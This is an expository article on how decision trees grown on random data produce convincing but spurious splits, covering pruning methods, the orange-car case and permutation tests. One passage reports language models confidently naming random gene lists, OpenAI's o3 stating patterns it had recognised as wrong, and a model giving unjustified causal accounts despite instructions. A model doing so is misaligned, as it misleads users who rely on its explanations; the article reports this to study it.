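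They also tested the method on data where nobody knows which attributes matter, by adding a shuffled copy of every attribute. The copies can have no real relation to the outcome. On a chemical data set with 41 attributes, a selection procedure based on ordinary forest scores picked an average of 14.7 shuffled copies, all of them continuous, even though the target was for at most a tenth of its selections to be false. With the added noise, it picked none. The fix hardly changed the rankings from XGBoost, a popular method that builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors, and in some settings it made them slightly worse.

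Adding noise is better suited to producing a ranking than to building a tree that someone will read. The noise makes the values of a yes/no attribute all differ slightly, so a program can split the records originally coded 0, and the printed tree may include a test of whether a patient's sex is below 0.00003.

Other corrections separate the choice of attribute from the choice of threshold. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) chooses an attribute by a permutation test, then searches for a threshold on that attribute. The test compares the attribute's association with the outcome to the associations found after shuffling. Having more possible thresholds then gives an attribute much less of an advantage. An established forest of this type did well in Li and Melikechi's simulations, with a ranking accuracy of 0.92 in the simplest setting. On the bladder cancer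 data, however, it gave stage a median rank of 40.5, no better than the ordinary forest. One data set is thin evidence against a method, but this result suggests that fair selection of attributes doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking.

SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide each prediction among the attributes, does not avoid the problem, though some analysts hope it will. It describes the model it is given, including any chance splits. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) notes that the preference for many-valued attributes affects SHAP values as well as impurity scores. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a pessimistic version of SHAP that lowers the scores of attributes whose apparent importance is unstable. This reduces the credit given to useless many-valued attributes, but the paper does not claim to remove the bias entirely.

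One experiment gave the opposite result for single trees. In *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) generated data from a known tree in which three continuous attributes had no effect and a yes/no attribute mattered most. With 5,000 cases, a pruned CART tree gave each useless attribute about 0.01 per cent of the total importance, while SHAP, applied to an XGBoost model, gave each between 6 and 7 per cent. Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo work for a company that sells a competitor to CART, so CART's good result is credible. The real splits in the data were strong and there were many cases, so the useless attributes seldom won a split near the top of the tree, and pruning could remove most of the splits they won lower down.

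Normalised importance scores add up to 100 per cent even when no attribute is related to the outcome. Li and Melikechi prove that if all the attributes are continuous, statistically interchangeable and unrelated to the outcome, they have the same expected score. Ten columns of random numbers will therefore get about 10 per cent each on average, with some scoring higher and others lower in any one sample.

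## Why the leaves look certain and pruning does not remove them all

Each question in the coin-flip tree roughly halves the groups, leaving about 50 cases in each after the first question, 25 after the second, 12 after the third and 6 after the fourth. A group of $k$ cases picked without regard to class is pure (all "yes" or all "no") with probability $2^{1-k}$, which is one in 2,048 for 12 cases, one in 32 for 6 and one in 4 for 3. Small groups are therefore often pure by luck, even before the program selects questions that separate the classes.

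The stopping rule also makes the leaves look certain. C4.5 splits a mixed group again, which gives it another chance to produce pure groups, but it stops splitting a group that is already pure. It then prints a count with no errors listed, such as (6.0), beside the leaf.

C5.0, the successor to C4.5, is slightly more cautious. *Class Probability Calculations*, a page on CRAN, the package archive for the statistical language R, gives an example of a leaf that gets four of its six iris flowers right. C5.0 gives the predicted species a probability of 0.619 instead of 0.667. Adding one imaginary flower, divided equally among the three species, produces this figure. If labels were assigned by coin flip and all six cases in a leaf happened to share one, the same adjustment would give that label a probability of 6.5/7, or 93 per cent, when the true probability is 50 per cent.

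### How many pure rules chance supplies

A branch with three questions is a rule with three conditions, such as "attribute 2 is heads, attribute 5 is tails and attribute 9 is heads". There are 120 ways to choose three attributes out of ten and eight ways to assign their values, which makes 960 possible rules.

A case satisfies a given rule with probability 1/8, and it satisfies the rule and belongs to class "no" with probability 1/16. The rule covers only "yes" cases if none of the 100 cases does both, which has probability $(15/16)^{100}$, or 0.0016. Doubling this to include rules that cover only "no" cases, the expected number of pure rules is

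$$960\times 2\times\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{100}\approx 3.0 .$$

With more conditions, some rules cover no cases at all, and the calculation has to leave those out. For $m$ conditions the expected number of pure rules that cover at least one case is

$$\binom{10}{m}2^m\times 2\left[\left(1-2^{-m-1}\right)^{100}-\left(1-2^{-m}\right)^{100}\right].$$

| Conditions | Possible rules | Average cases per rule | Expected pure rules | Of these, with three or more cases |
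|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 25 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 960 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 6.25 | 270 | 177 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 3.1 | 2,665 | 710 |

The pure rules with three conditions cover between six and seven cases each on average. So a data set made entirely of coin flips typically contains a few short rules that held six or seven times without exception, and hundreds of slightly longer ones.

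A greedy tree examines only a small fraction of the possible rules. At the third level it has four nodes to split, with eight unused attributes at each and two branches per attribute, so it examines 64 of the 960 rules. At the fourth level it examines 112 of the 3,360. Even if the tree had chosen all its earlier questions at random, about six of those 112 rules would be pure and cover at least three cases. Choosing each question to make the groups more uneven, as a greedy tree does, raises that number.

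### Search makes small leaves less reliable

Small leaves would be unreliable even without a search, because a few cases can easily have the wrong majority. Frank measured how much the search adds to the error. This can't be measured on the coin-flip data, where every leaf is wrong half the time whatever its size, so the experiment needs unbalanced classes. Frank used a single numeric attribute and two classes, with class A making up 25 per cent of cases at every value of the attribute. The best classifier always predicts B and is wrong 25 per cent of the time.

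Frank compared two ways of cutting the attribute's range into ten pieces, where each piece predicts the majority class of its training cases. The first chooses the cuts at random, requiring only that every piece contain a training case. The second chooses, from all possible sets of cuts, the one with the fewest errors on the training cases.

For the random pieces the error is easy to calculate. A piece that predicts A is wrong 75 per cent of the time, and a piece that predicts B is wrong 25 per cent of the time, so the expected error is

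$$0.25+0.5\times P(\text{A has the majority in the piece}).$$

This gives 37.5 per cent for a piece with one training case and 30 per cent for a piece with five. Averaged over 100 training sets, the random classifier needed about 200 training cases to come close to the ideal 25 per cent.

The minimum-error classifier did worse than the random one. Both had ten pieces, so the difference must come from the search. In a further run with 10,000 training sets of 100 cases each, small pieces found by searching were much less accurate than random pieces of the same size, while large pieces were about equally accurate. The search also produced more pieces with fewer than five cases. The easiest way to reduce training errors is to isolate spots where a few A cases happen to lie side by side, and a piece that predicts A for such a spot will misclassify about three quarters of the new cases that fall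 there.

The same concentration of errors appears in real data. Weiss and Hirsh (2000), in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*, ran C4.5 without pruning on 30 data sets and recorded which leaves misclassified new cases. On a data set of votes in the US Congress, leaves that had classified four or fewer training cases correctly accounted for 73 per cent of the errors but only 5 per cent of the correct predictions. Large leaves did not account for a disproportionate share of the errors in any of the 30 data sets.

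These are all reasons to remove small leaves after growing the tree, and C4.5 does so with a method called error-based pruning.

### C4.5's pessimistic estimate

C4.5 doesn't take an error-free leaf at face value. For a leaf with $N$ training cases and $E$ errors, it asks how high the true error rate could be before so few errors became surprising. The answer, written $U_{CF}(E,N)$, is the error rate $p$ at which

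$$\sum_{i=0}^{E}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i}=CF,$$

where the confidence level $CF$ is 25 per cent unless the user changes it. With no errors the equation reduces to $(1-p)^N=CF$, so

$$U_{25\%}(0,N)=1-0.25^{1/N}.$$

For a leaf with six cases and no errors this is 0.206. It is 0.143 for nine cases and 0.75 for a single case. (For leaves with errors, C4.5 uses an approximation.)

The program multiplies each limit by the number of cases to get a predicted number of errors. Working from the bottom of the tree upwards, it replaces a subtree with a leaf when the leaf's predicted errors are no higher. Quinlan's 1993 book has an example, quoted in a forum question by hua, in *how does pessimistic error pruning in c4 5 algorithm working*. A split divides 16 members of Congress into leaves of six Democrats, nine Democrats and one Republican. The predicted errors are

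$$6\times0.206+9\times0.143+1\times0.75=3.273 .$$

One leaf predicting "Democrat" for all sixteen cases would make one training error, and its predicted errors are 16 × 0.157, or 2.512. C4.5 therefore removes the split because one Republican is too little evidence for a separate leaf, even though the split fits the training cases perfectly.

The method is much less effective when the classes are evenly mixed, as they are in most nodes of the coin-flip tree. Suppose a node has six "yes" cases and six "no" cases, and some attribute happens to separate them perfectly into two leaves. C4.5 predicts 6 × 0.206 errors for each leaf, or about 2.5 in total. A single leaf in their place would misclassify six of the twelve cases, and C4.5 would predict about 7.7 errors for it. C4.5 therefore keeps the two leaves, although each will be wrong on half of the new cases that reach it.

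A coin-flip attribute that sends six of the twelve cases each way separates them this cleanly only one time in 462. But C4.5 would also keep a much weaker split. If one branch has four "yes" and two "no" and the other has the reverse, the predicted errors are 6.7, which is still below 7.7. An attribute that sends six cases each way produces a split at least this uneven 57 per cent of the time, and at this depth C4.5 can choose among seven unused attributes, so a chance split will usually survive at a node like this one.

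The formula fails because it assumes that the leaf's conditions and prediction were chosen before seeing the data. If they had been, 20.6 per cent would be a reasonable, mildly pessimistic estimate of the error rate, because at that rate six cases would all agree with the prediction one time in four. But C4.5 found the leaf by searching for pure groups. The coin-flip data contain on average about 30 pure four-condition rules with six or more cases, and the formula would give each a predicted error of 20.6 per cent or less. Dividing the 25 per cent by 112, as a crude allowance for the 112 rules that the tree examines at that level, would raise the limit for six error-free cases to 64 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

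The selection effect also occurs at the pruning stage. *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning* (Jensen, 1997) points out that most common pruning methods ignore how many subtrees the program has examined. Quinlan acknowledged that the error estimate is a heuristic and not statistically sound. Frank reviews a 1997 comparison by Floriana Esposito and colleagues and concludes that it reliably shows that error-based pruning leaves trees too large.

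### Pruning against fresh cases

One improvement is to judge the tree on cases that were not used to grow it. Reduced-error pruning, which Quinlan proposed in 1987, sets some of the data aside as a pruning set. It sends those cases down the finished tree and counts the errors at every node. Then, working from the bottom up, it replaces a subtree with a leaf whenever the leaf would make no more errors on the pruning set than the subtree. The result is the most accurate pruned version of the tree on that set, and the smallest one with that accuracy.

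This method failed to reduce the tree to a single leaf in Frank's coin-flip experiment. When Frank repeated the experiment with samples of 50 to 500 cases, the pruned trees became larger as the sample grew, so collecting more random data would make the tree look like a more elaborate explanation.

The fresh cases give an unbiased count of errors for any one subtree, but the method tests every subtree separately, and some will pass by luck. Suppose a subtree and the leaf that might replace it disagree about $d$ of the pruning cases. Exactly one of them is right on each of those cases, and each is equally likely to be right because the class is a coin flip. The subtree stays if it is right more often than the leaf. The probability of this is 1/2 when $d$ is 1 or 3, 1/4 when $d$ is 2, and 5/16 when $d$ is 4. If they disagree about at least one case, the useless subtree has at least a one-in-four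 chance of staying. With ten such subtrees in separate parts of the tree, the chance that at least one stays is at least 94 per cent.

A subtree at the bottom that survives pruning by chance can then keep all the questions above it in the tree. Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2001), in *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, study a version of the method in which a replacement leaf predicts the majority class among the pruning cases that reach it, so it makes as many errors as there are minority cases at the node. A node's two branches together never have more minority cases than the node itself. After pruning, each branch makes at most as many errors as it has minority cases, and a branch containing a surviving subtree makes fewer. The node's subtree therefore makes fewer errors than a leaf would, and it stays too. The same argument applies to each node above it, up to the root.

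In this version, the method finds the correct single leaf only if it prunes every subtree. Elomaa and Kääriäinen prove that when the class is independent of the attributes and every subtree receives at least one pruning case, the probability of pruning a node is below a bound that shrinks exponentially as the tree beneath it grows. Subtrees that receive no pruning cases are always pruned, which helps a little. In another version, where replacement leaves take their class from the growing cases, surviving subtrees usually keep the root from becoming a leaf, but not always.

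Although a whole data set of pure noise is artificial, Elomaa and Kääriäinen point out that pure noise is realistic at the lower levels of a tree, where the program has already used all the relevant attributes, so every real tree that grows far enough ends up splitting noise.

This may explain a pattern that Oates and Jensen reported in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997). They ran five pruning methods on 19 data sets with training sets of increasing size. The trees often kept growing in proportion to the number of training cases after accuracy had stopped rising significantly. Randomly discarding part of the training data often gave a much smaller tree that was just as accurate. They also examined a published technique that shrinks trees by discarding selected training cases, and found that much of its effect came simply from having fewer cases.

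If most of the extra splits fit noise, one would expect the tree to grow in proportion to the data. Each pruning decision near the bottom of the tree involves about a dozen cases, regardless of the size of the data set. Ten times as much data produces about ten times as many of these small groups, each with a similar chance of containing a split that survives pruning. A large tree from a large data set may therefore contain no more real structure than a small tree from a tenth of the data.

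### The case for pruning, and what more of it costs

Pruning does help. According to Weiss and Hirsh, on the congressional votes it reduced the number of leaves with fewer than ten correctly classified training cases from 45 to 7, and the error on new cases from 6.9 to 5.3 per cent. Over all 30 data sets, the average error fell from 18.4 to 17.5 per cent.

Cost-complexity pruning, the method in CART, also avoids some of the weaknesses described above. For each subtree $T_t$ below a node $t$ it calculates

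$$\alpha=\frac{R(t)-R(T_t)}{L(T_t)-1},$$

where $R(t)$ is the training error if the node becomes a leaf, $R(T_t)$ is the training error of the subtree and $L(T_t)$ is its number of leaves. This is the increase in training error for each leaf saved. CART removes the subtree with the lowest $\alpha$, recalculates, and continues until only the root is left. That produces a short series of trees, each contained in the one before.

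The program then chooses among them by cross-validation. It divides the data into, say, ten parts, grows and prunes a new tree on nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. Because the program grows each tree from scratch, the left-out cases test the search for splits as well as the splits it found. A leaf that fits the nine parts by chance has no advantage on the tenth, which was not used to find it.

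CART usually adds the one-standard-error rule, which picks the smallest tree whose estimated error is within one standard error of the best tree's. With 100 coin-flip cases the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the rule picks the root alone unless a larger tree's estimated error is lower by more than that. This can still happen by chance, but only if a whole tree does well in cross-validation, whereas reduced-error pruning leaves splits in place if even one small subtree does well by chance.

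Comparisons on real data favor cost-complexity pruning on tree size. Frank describes a 1995 study by Mehta and colleagues in which it produced smaller trees than error-based pruning, with similar error rates. In Quinlan's 1987 comparison, it produced the smallest trees, but they were slightly less accurate than those from reduced-error pruning and an early form of C4.5's method. Quinlan thought it had pruned too much.

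Frank measured how stricter pruning affects tree size and accuracy on 27 standard data sets. He required each subtree that survived reduced-error pruning to pass a significance test as well, and chose the strictness for each data set by cross-validation. The trees became significantly smaller on 24 data sets and significantly less accurate on five. When he added the one-standard-error rule, those counts rose to 26 and 13. The following figures compare ordinary reduced-error pruning with this strictest version.

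| Data set | Nodes, ordinary | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Nodes, strictest | Accuracy, strictest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 48.6 | 68.8 | 2.3 | 69.7 |
| australian | 34.3 | 84.3 | 3.7 | 85.5 |
| audiology | 40.2 | 72.8 | 31.0 | 70.0 |
| primary-tumor | 49.9 | 37.7 | 23.5 | 35.6 |
| vowel | 280.9 | 71.6 | 280.9 | 71.6 |

On the breast cancer data, pruning could remove almost the entire tree without any loss of accuracy, so anyone who interpreted its 49 nodes would have been interpreting mostly noise. On the vowel data, cross-validation chose no extra pruning, and the tree kept its 281 nodes. Frank also tried a different remedy there, which Oates and Jensen had proposed in 1999. It judges each subtree on a random half of the pruning cases, and it reduced accuracy by more than 8 per cent. A tree's size before strict pruning is thus a poor guide to how much of its structure is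 real.

Pruning that removes more chance splits can also remove more genuine ones. Frank showed this with an artificial problem in which the class depended on whether the number of ones among the binary attributes was even or odd. The correct tree has a separate leaf for every combination of values, and removing any part of it makes it less accurate. The tests that had removed the most chance splits from the coin-flip trees also removed the most genuine splits here. A small genuine leaf can have the same counts as a small leaf produced by chance, so a rule that uses only the counts cannot distinguish them.

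Pruning can also reduce the accuracy of the leaves that a reader is most likely to trust. When C4.5 removes a small leaf, its cases move into a larger one, which may have been more accurate without them. Weiss and Hirsh examined just enough of the largest leaves in each tree to cover 10 per cent of the training cases. On a data set about colic in horses, those leaves were wrong on 1.8 per cent of new cases without pruning and 20.2 per cent with it, even though pruning reduced the whole tree's error from 16.3 to 14.7 per cent. On the data sets where errors were least concentrated in small leaves, pruning increased the overall error.

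Frank cites experiments from 1992 in which Cullen Schaffer found that it is often better not to prune at all when there are few training cases relative to the complexity of the domain. With so little data, a real but rare pattern may be supported by only three or four cases, and pure groups of that size are also the ones most easily produced by chance.

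## Why the top levels read like an explanation

Someone who accepts that small leaves are unreliable may still trust the tree's first two or three questions. There is a sound statistical reason to do so, because C4.5 chooses the root using all the cases, and chance distorts scores less in a large group than in a small one. At the root of a 100-case tree, an attribute that really divides the population into groups with 70 and 30 per cent "yes" will usually score higher than ten attributes set by coin flips. Two levels down, one of those ten could easily score higher than the real attribute.

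### One question is often nearly enough

Experience with real data also seems to support trusting the top of the tree. In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Holte (1993) tested 1R, a program that builds trees with a single question. For each attribute, 1R predicts the most common class at each value, and it keeps the attribute whose predictions have the fewest errors on the training cases. Holte compared 1R with a 1990 release of C4.5 on 16 data sets, training on two thirds of the cases, testing on the rest, and averaging the results over 25 random splits.

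1R was on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4.5. Much of that gap came from two data sets, on chess and soybeans, and the average difference on the other 14 was 3.1 points. On votes in the US Congress, 1R got 95.2 per cent right and C4.5 got 95.6. C4.5's trees had an average maximum depth of 6.6 questions, but a typical case passed through only 2.3 of them, so the top levels usually determined the classification. A reply, *In Defense of C4.5*, argued that the difference in accuracy was significant, though small in absolute terms.

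But a one-question tree also matches the full tree on coin flips, where both are right half the time. Its root is shown to carry information only if the tree beats a rule that always predicts the most common class. 1R did so on most of Holte's data sets, often by a wide margin. On mushrooms, for example, it scored 98.4 per cent against 51.8. It did worse than the rule on two medical data sets, scoring 68.7 per cent against 70.3 on breast cancer and 76.3 against 79.4 on hepatitis. 1R still picked an attribute each time, because the algorithm has no option to pick none. On the same breast cancer data, Frank's strictest pruning removed almost the whole tree without loss of accuracy.

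Even when some attribute is informative, the program may pick a different one. Holte calculated how accurate 1R would have been if it had always chosen the rule that did best on the test cases. On a data set of 57 labour negotiations, its accuracy would have risen from 71.5 to 87.4 per cent. Part of that rise is a selection effect, because the best of up to 16 rules on about 19 test cases will look more accurate than it is.

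### The same tree with the names changed

In the coin-flip example, the tree must still split on some attribute first. Suppose someone gives the ten columns medical headings, such as "smoker", "over 50" and "lives alone", and calls the class "readmitted to hospital within a year". The tree splits first on "lives alone", then on "smoker" for patients who live alone and on "over 50" for those who don't. A reader might conclude that readmission depends on habits for patients who live alone and mostly on age for the others.

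If we swap the headings "lives alone" and "smoker", the coin flips stay the same, so C4.5 grows the same tree with the two names exchanged. The tree now splits first on smoking, then on living alone among the smokers and on age among the non-smokers. The natural story is now that smoking causes the harm and that smokers with nobody to look after them fare worst, which is about as convincing as the story under the original headings.

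The two trees are also equally probable. Every column is an independent set of fair coin flips, so a table $D$ has the same probability as the table $\pi D$ that results from rearranging its columns in some order $\pi$. The learner pays no attention to the names, so rearranging the columns rearranges the names in the tree and does nothing else. For any tree $T$, therefore,

$$P(T)=P(\pi T).$$

Each attribute has a one-in-ten chance of being the root, even with a million cases. These chances are slightly unequal if the program breaks exact ties by column order.

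The root can be any of ten attributes, and each of its two children can be any of the other nine, which makes 10 × 9 × 9 = 810 arrangements. In 720 of them, the three attributes are all different. Renaming the attributes can turn any of these 720 into any other, so they are all equally probable. For the same reason, the 90 arrangements with one attribute under both branches are as probable as each other. Any particular arrangement has a probability of roughly one in 810. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the class column gives an equally probable tree in which living alone protects people from readmission.

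The chance that a tree grown on noise will make sense to a reader is therefore roughly the share of the 810 arrangements for which that reader could think of an explanation. That share is probably high, because people seldom record an attribute without some reason to think it matters.

### What the drawing leaves out, and what it adds

A drawing of the tree's top three questions leaves out the candidates the program rejected. In the coin-flip example, the program compared ten attributes at the root and nine at each child, 28 candidates in all. With ten numeric attributes and 100 distinct values in each, it would compare 990 possible cuts at the root and about 980 more at the two children, so the three printed thresholds would be the best of nearly 2,000.

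The drawing also doesn't show how narrowly the root attribute beat the runner-up. In the coin-flip tree, the root attribute gains 0.027 bits on average and the runner-up about 0.016. In roughly half of such data sets, changing the class of one well-chosen case out of the hundred would put a different attribute at the root. C4.5 prints counts only at the leaves, so the reader can't see how well the root question separates the classes. The class proportions on either side of the root typically differ by about 20 percentage points with 100 coin-flip cases and by about two with 10,000, but the question looks the same on the page.

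Readers also see things in the drawing that did not come from the data. The headings remind them of what they already know about smoking or age. The conditions are short enough to remember, and their order suggests a ranking of causes. But a tree has to split on one attribute first even if two matter equally, so one appears at the root and the other lower down, perhaps twice.

### Orange cars

In 2012 the *Seattle Times* reported that orange used cars are the least likely to be lemons. The finding came from a competition on the website Kaggle, where analysts built models to predict which of 72,983 used cars were bad buys. Overall, 12.3 per cent of the cars were bad buys, compared with 8.2 per cent of the orange ones (34 of 415). The consultant Eric Siegel recalls in *Sound data science* (INFORMS, 2016) that the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and National Public Radio also ran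 the finding.

One early explanation was that people who choose an unusual colour feel more connected to the car and take better care of it. The newspaper considered a similar idea, that flashy colours attract car fanatics, but dropped it because purple cars had the worst record. In *Are Orange Cars Really not Lemons?*, Elder and Bullard (2013) report a colleague's suggestion that other drivers see orange cars more easily and so hit them less often. They had wondered themselves whether only a few manufacturers make orange cars. They remark that explanations "are readily invented after a finding is made".

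A standard one-sided test comparing orange cars with all the others gives a p-value of 0.00675, meaning that a bad-buy rate this low would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But nobody had singled out orange before seeing the data. Elder and Bullard therefore shuffled the "bad buy" labels among the cars 10,000 times and noted the most unusual colour in each shuffle. In 16.4 per cent of the shuffles, some colour stood out at least as much as orange had, whether as unusually good or unusually bad. Counting only unusually good colours, the figure was 7.2 per cent. Siegel considers even this optimistic, since the analysts had also examined make, model, year and size.

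The full figures contain a further surprise. The last column gives the two-sided p-value for each colour against all the others, as a percentage.

| Colour | Cars | Bad buys (%) | p-value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 5,231 | 14.1 | 0.004 |
| black | 7,627 | 11.2 | 0.4 |
| blue | 10,347 | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| orange | 415 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| purple | 373 | 15.0 | 12.5 |

Orange is only the fourth most unusual colour, and the evidence about gold is far stronger. People noticed orange, and tried to explain it, because it stood out in a bar chart of percentages, which took no account of the number of cars. Differences as large as those across all 15 colours would arise by chance about five times in a million, so colour and reliability are almost certainly related in these data, and a tree that split on colour would have found a real relationship. In the case of gold, Elder and Bullard suspect that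 colour may be a proxy for something else, such as the car's age.

The case against the car-fanatic theory was shaky too. Purple's poor record is well within what chance produces in 373 cars.

### What makes a rule believable

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) studied more systematically what people find convincing. In five experiments, 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada made about 3,000 judgments. In the main task, participants saw two rules that a program had learned from data and said which was more plausible. The rules concerned traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers chose these topics so that participants would understand the rules but could not reliably tell whether they were true.

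Short conditions make a tree easy to read, but they don't explain why people find it believable. Participants found longer rules more plausible for cities and mushrooms (rank correlations between length and plausibility of 0.20 and 0.37), and length made no clear difference for traffic or films. Some of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and", which in everyday speech can widen a group instead of narrowing it. When participants were screened for this misunderstanding, the preference disappeared for cities but persisted for mushrooms. In an earlier study by Kononenko (1993), medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that listed the evidence from every attribute, both for and against.

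Perceived relevance seems to explain much of this. Other workers rated how relevant each condition sounded, and for cities and films, people tended to prefer the rule whose conditions sounded more relevant. The effect was strongest for a rule's single most relevant condition, which suggests that one such condition can make the whole rule convincing. Trees fitted to noise often contain one. If four of the ten headings on the coin-flip columns sound relevant to the outcome, five out of six arrangements with three different attributes will include at least one of them.

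People also seem to trust rules whose conditions are related. In earlier work by Paulheim, a rule that explained a city's quality of life by its being a European capital of culture with many book publishers was more acceptable than one that combined the capital of culture title with the number of airlines founded there.

The experiment on sample size is the most worrying for anyone reading small leaves. One group of participants comparing the film rules also saw how many films each rule covered and what percentage it got right. In one pair, one rule covered 995 films and was right on 52 per cent of them, while the other covered 55 films and was right on 53 per cent. Participants favoured rules with higher percentages (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no detectable effect. Readers like these would find a leaf that is right on six cases out of six more convincing than one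 that is right on 90 out of 100.

All these rules came from real data, so Fürnkranz and colleagues did not measure how often people accept a rule produced by chance alone.

### Explaining what chance put together

There seem to be no experiments in which people explain trees grown on random data, but genetics has a close equivalent. Laboratory studies often produce lists of genes that were active together, and a biologist must then work out what the genes have in common. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2024) gave this task to five language models. The models had to name each list's shared function and state a confidence between 0 and 1, and could answer that the genes were unrelated. Some lists came from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of gene functions, and others were random.

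GPT-4 declined to name 87 per cent of the random lists and stated high or medium confidence in 98 per cent of the real ones. Gemini Pro and Mixtral were confident about random lists as well. Stated confidence is not a statistical test, as *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* points out, and GPT-4's caution may not carry over to other tasks. In *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), language models looking for the regularity in a series sometimes stated patterns that contradicted the series. OpenAI's o3 did this even when it had identified the pattern as wrong. Explanations from o3 and a related model included atomic numbers, tarot and telephone country codes. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), a model explaining unusual days in people's phone and activity records gave plausible causal accounts that the records did not justify, although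 it had been told to separate observation from interpretation.

People do much the same when they explain their own choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. Specialists also treat a good story as confirmation. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* reviewed papers on 153 leading programs for analysing gene lists. Only 61 of the papers included any validation, and the most common kind was "consistency with biological knowledge". The review found that the more often researchers used a validation method, the less reliable it was.

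### How much a good story is worth

Whether a sensible-looking top is evidence of real structure depends on how often random data would produce one. Bayes' rule in its odds form makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{structure}\mid\text{sensible})}{P(\text{noise}\mid\text{sensible})}=\frac{P(\text{sensible}\mid\text{structure})}{P(\text{sensible}\mid\text{noise})}\times\frac{P(\text{structure})}{P(\text{noise})}.$$

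The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a sensible-looking top appears in 95 per cent of data sets with real structure and in 90 per cent of random ones. The second figure describes a reader who can find a story for about 729 of the 810 arrangements. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, and someone who began with a 50 per cent belief in real structure should move to

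$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}=0.51 .$$

With the same figures, a top that makes no sense is more informative than one that does. It appears in 5 per cent of structured data sets and 10 per cent of random ones, so seeing one should lower the probability that the data have structure from 50 per cent to 33. A reader who can explain any tree also loses this information, because no tree will look wrong to them.

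GPT-4's answers about gene lists were stronger evidence than this because it often declined to give a name. It was at least seven times as likely to confidently name a real list as a random one, so a confident name would raise a 50 per cent probability that a list was real to about 88 per cent. But the real lists came from a public database that GPT-4 may have seen in training, so the ratio could be lower for new discoveries. GPT-4 confidently named 44 per cent of 300 gene lists from laboratory experiments.

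Knowledge of the subject is still useful. A cardiologist knows a great deal about which attributes are likely to matter, so a tree that matches the cardiologist's expectations should count as some evidence. But once the cardiologist has seen the tree, nobody can tell what they would have said about the other 809 arrangements. Writing the prediction down before anyone grows the tree solves this.

Suppose that the cardiologist names one attribute as the root. On the coin-flip data, the prediction comes true one time in ten. If it would come true 60 per cent of the time when there is real structure (again an invented figure), the likelihood ratio is 6, and a correct prediction raises the probability of real structure from 50 per cent to 86. A vaguer prediction is weaker evidence. If the cardiologist names five attributes and says the root will be one of them, the prediction is right half the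 time on noise. Even if it would be right 95 per cent of the time on structured data, a correct prediction would raise the probability only to 66 per cent. Predicting the direction of the difference as well strengthens the test, because that prediction is right only half the time on noise.

If the tree already exists, a specialist who hasn't seen it can still take a blind test. The analyst prints the tree twenty times, once with the true headings and nineteen times with the headings shuffled, and asks which is the original. If the data are random, the specialist will be right one time in twenty. The test works best when all the attributes are yes/no questions, since a threshold such as "above 140" would reveal which heading belongs with it.

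These methods can only support splits that someone already had reason to expect. People often grow trees hoping to find something new, and a list of expected attributes can't support an unexpected one at the root.

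## Tests that separate a real split from a chance one

If nobody expected a split, the evidence for it has to come from a test on the data. The analyst needs to know how good a tree the same program would grow if the class were unrelated to the attributes, and can find out by shuffling the class column and running the program again.

### Shuffling the class labels

A permutation test repeats the whole analysis on shuffled data:

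1. Choose a score in advance, such as the gain of the root split or the finished tree's accuracy in cross-validation.
2. Run the complete analysis on the real data, including the search for good settings, the growing and the pruning. Record the score $T_0$.
3. Shuffle the class labels among the cases and leave the attributes alone.
4. Run the complete analysis again, settings and pruning included, and record the new score.
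5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to get $B$ scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$. A common choice for $B$ is 999.
6. Calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_0\}}{B+1}.$$

If the class is unrelated to the attributes, all orders of the labels are equally probable, so the real score is no more likely to rank near the top than any shuffled score. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most one time in twenty. Users of AID lacked a formula for how high the best split's score gets by chance, and this test doesn't need one. Shuffling the labels also preserves the correlations between attributes and the number of possible thresholds, so the test accounts for both.

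Suppose that in one sample of the coin-flip data the best of the ten attributes gains 0.035 bits at the root. That corresponds to a chi-square value of 4.85, for which the standard tables give a p-value of 0.0276. But each shuffle also produces a best of ten, and it scores at least this well with probability

$$1-(1-0.0276)^{10}=0.24 .$$

About 240 of the 999 shuffles will match or beat the real root, and the analyst should conclude that the root is nothing unusual.

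The shuffled runs must include everything the analyst did to the real data. If the analyst tried five combinations of settings and kept the one with the best score, but used only that combination in the shuffled runs, the test would compare the best of five results with single results. If the five results were independent, a tree grown on noise would pass at the 5 per cent level 23 per cent of the time.

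Choosing among 20 settings by tenfold cross-validation requires fitting 200 trees, so repeating this for 999 shuffles requires about 200,000. The computing time is seldom a serious obstacle for small trees.

A more important limitation is that a low p-value only rules out pure noise. If smoking is strongly related to readmission, a tree with "smoker" at the root will pass even if every split below it is due to chance. The test also assumes that the cases are interchangeable. If the table contains ten visits by each patient, shuffling the visits separately can make the real tree look more unusual than it is, so the analyst should keep each patient's visits together when shuffling.

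### Checking the splits on new cases

An analyst can test each split separately on held-out data, meaning cases used neither to grow the tree nor to prune it. The analyst sends these cases down the finished tree and compares the class proportions in the two branches at each node. An ordinary significance test is valid here because the splits were fixed before anyone looked at the held-out cases.

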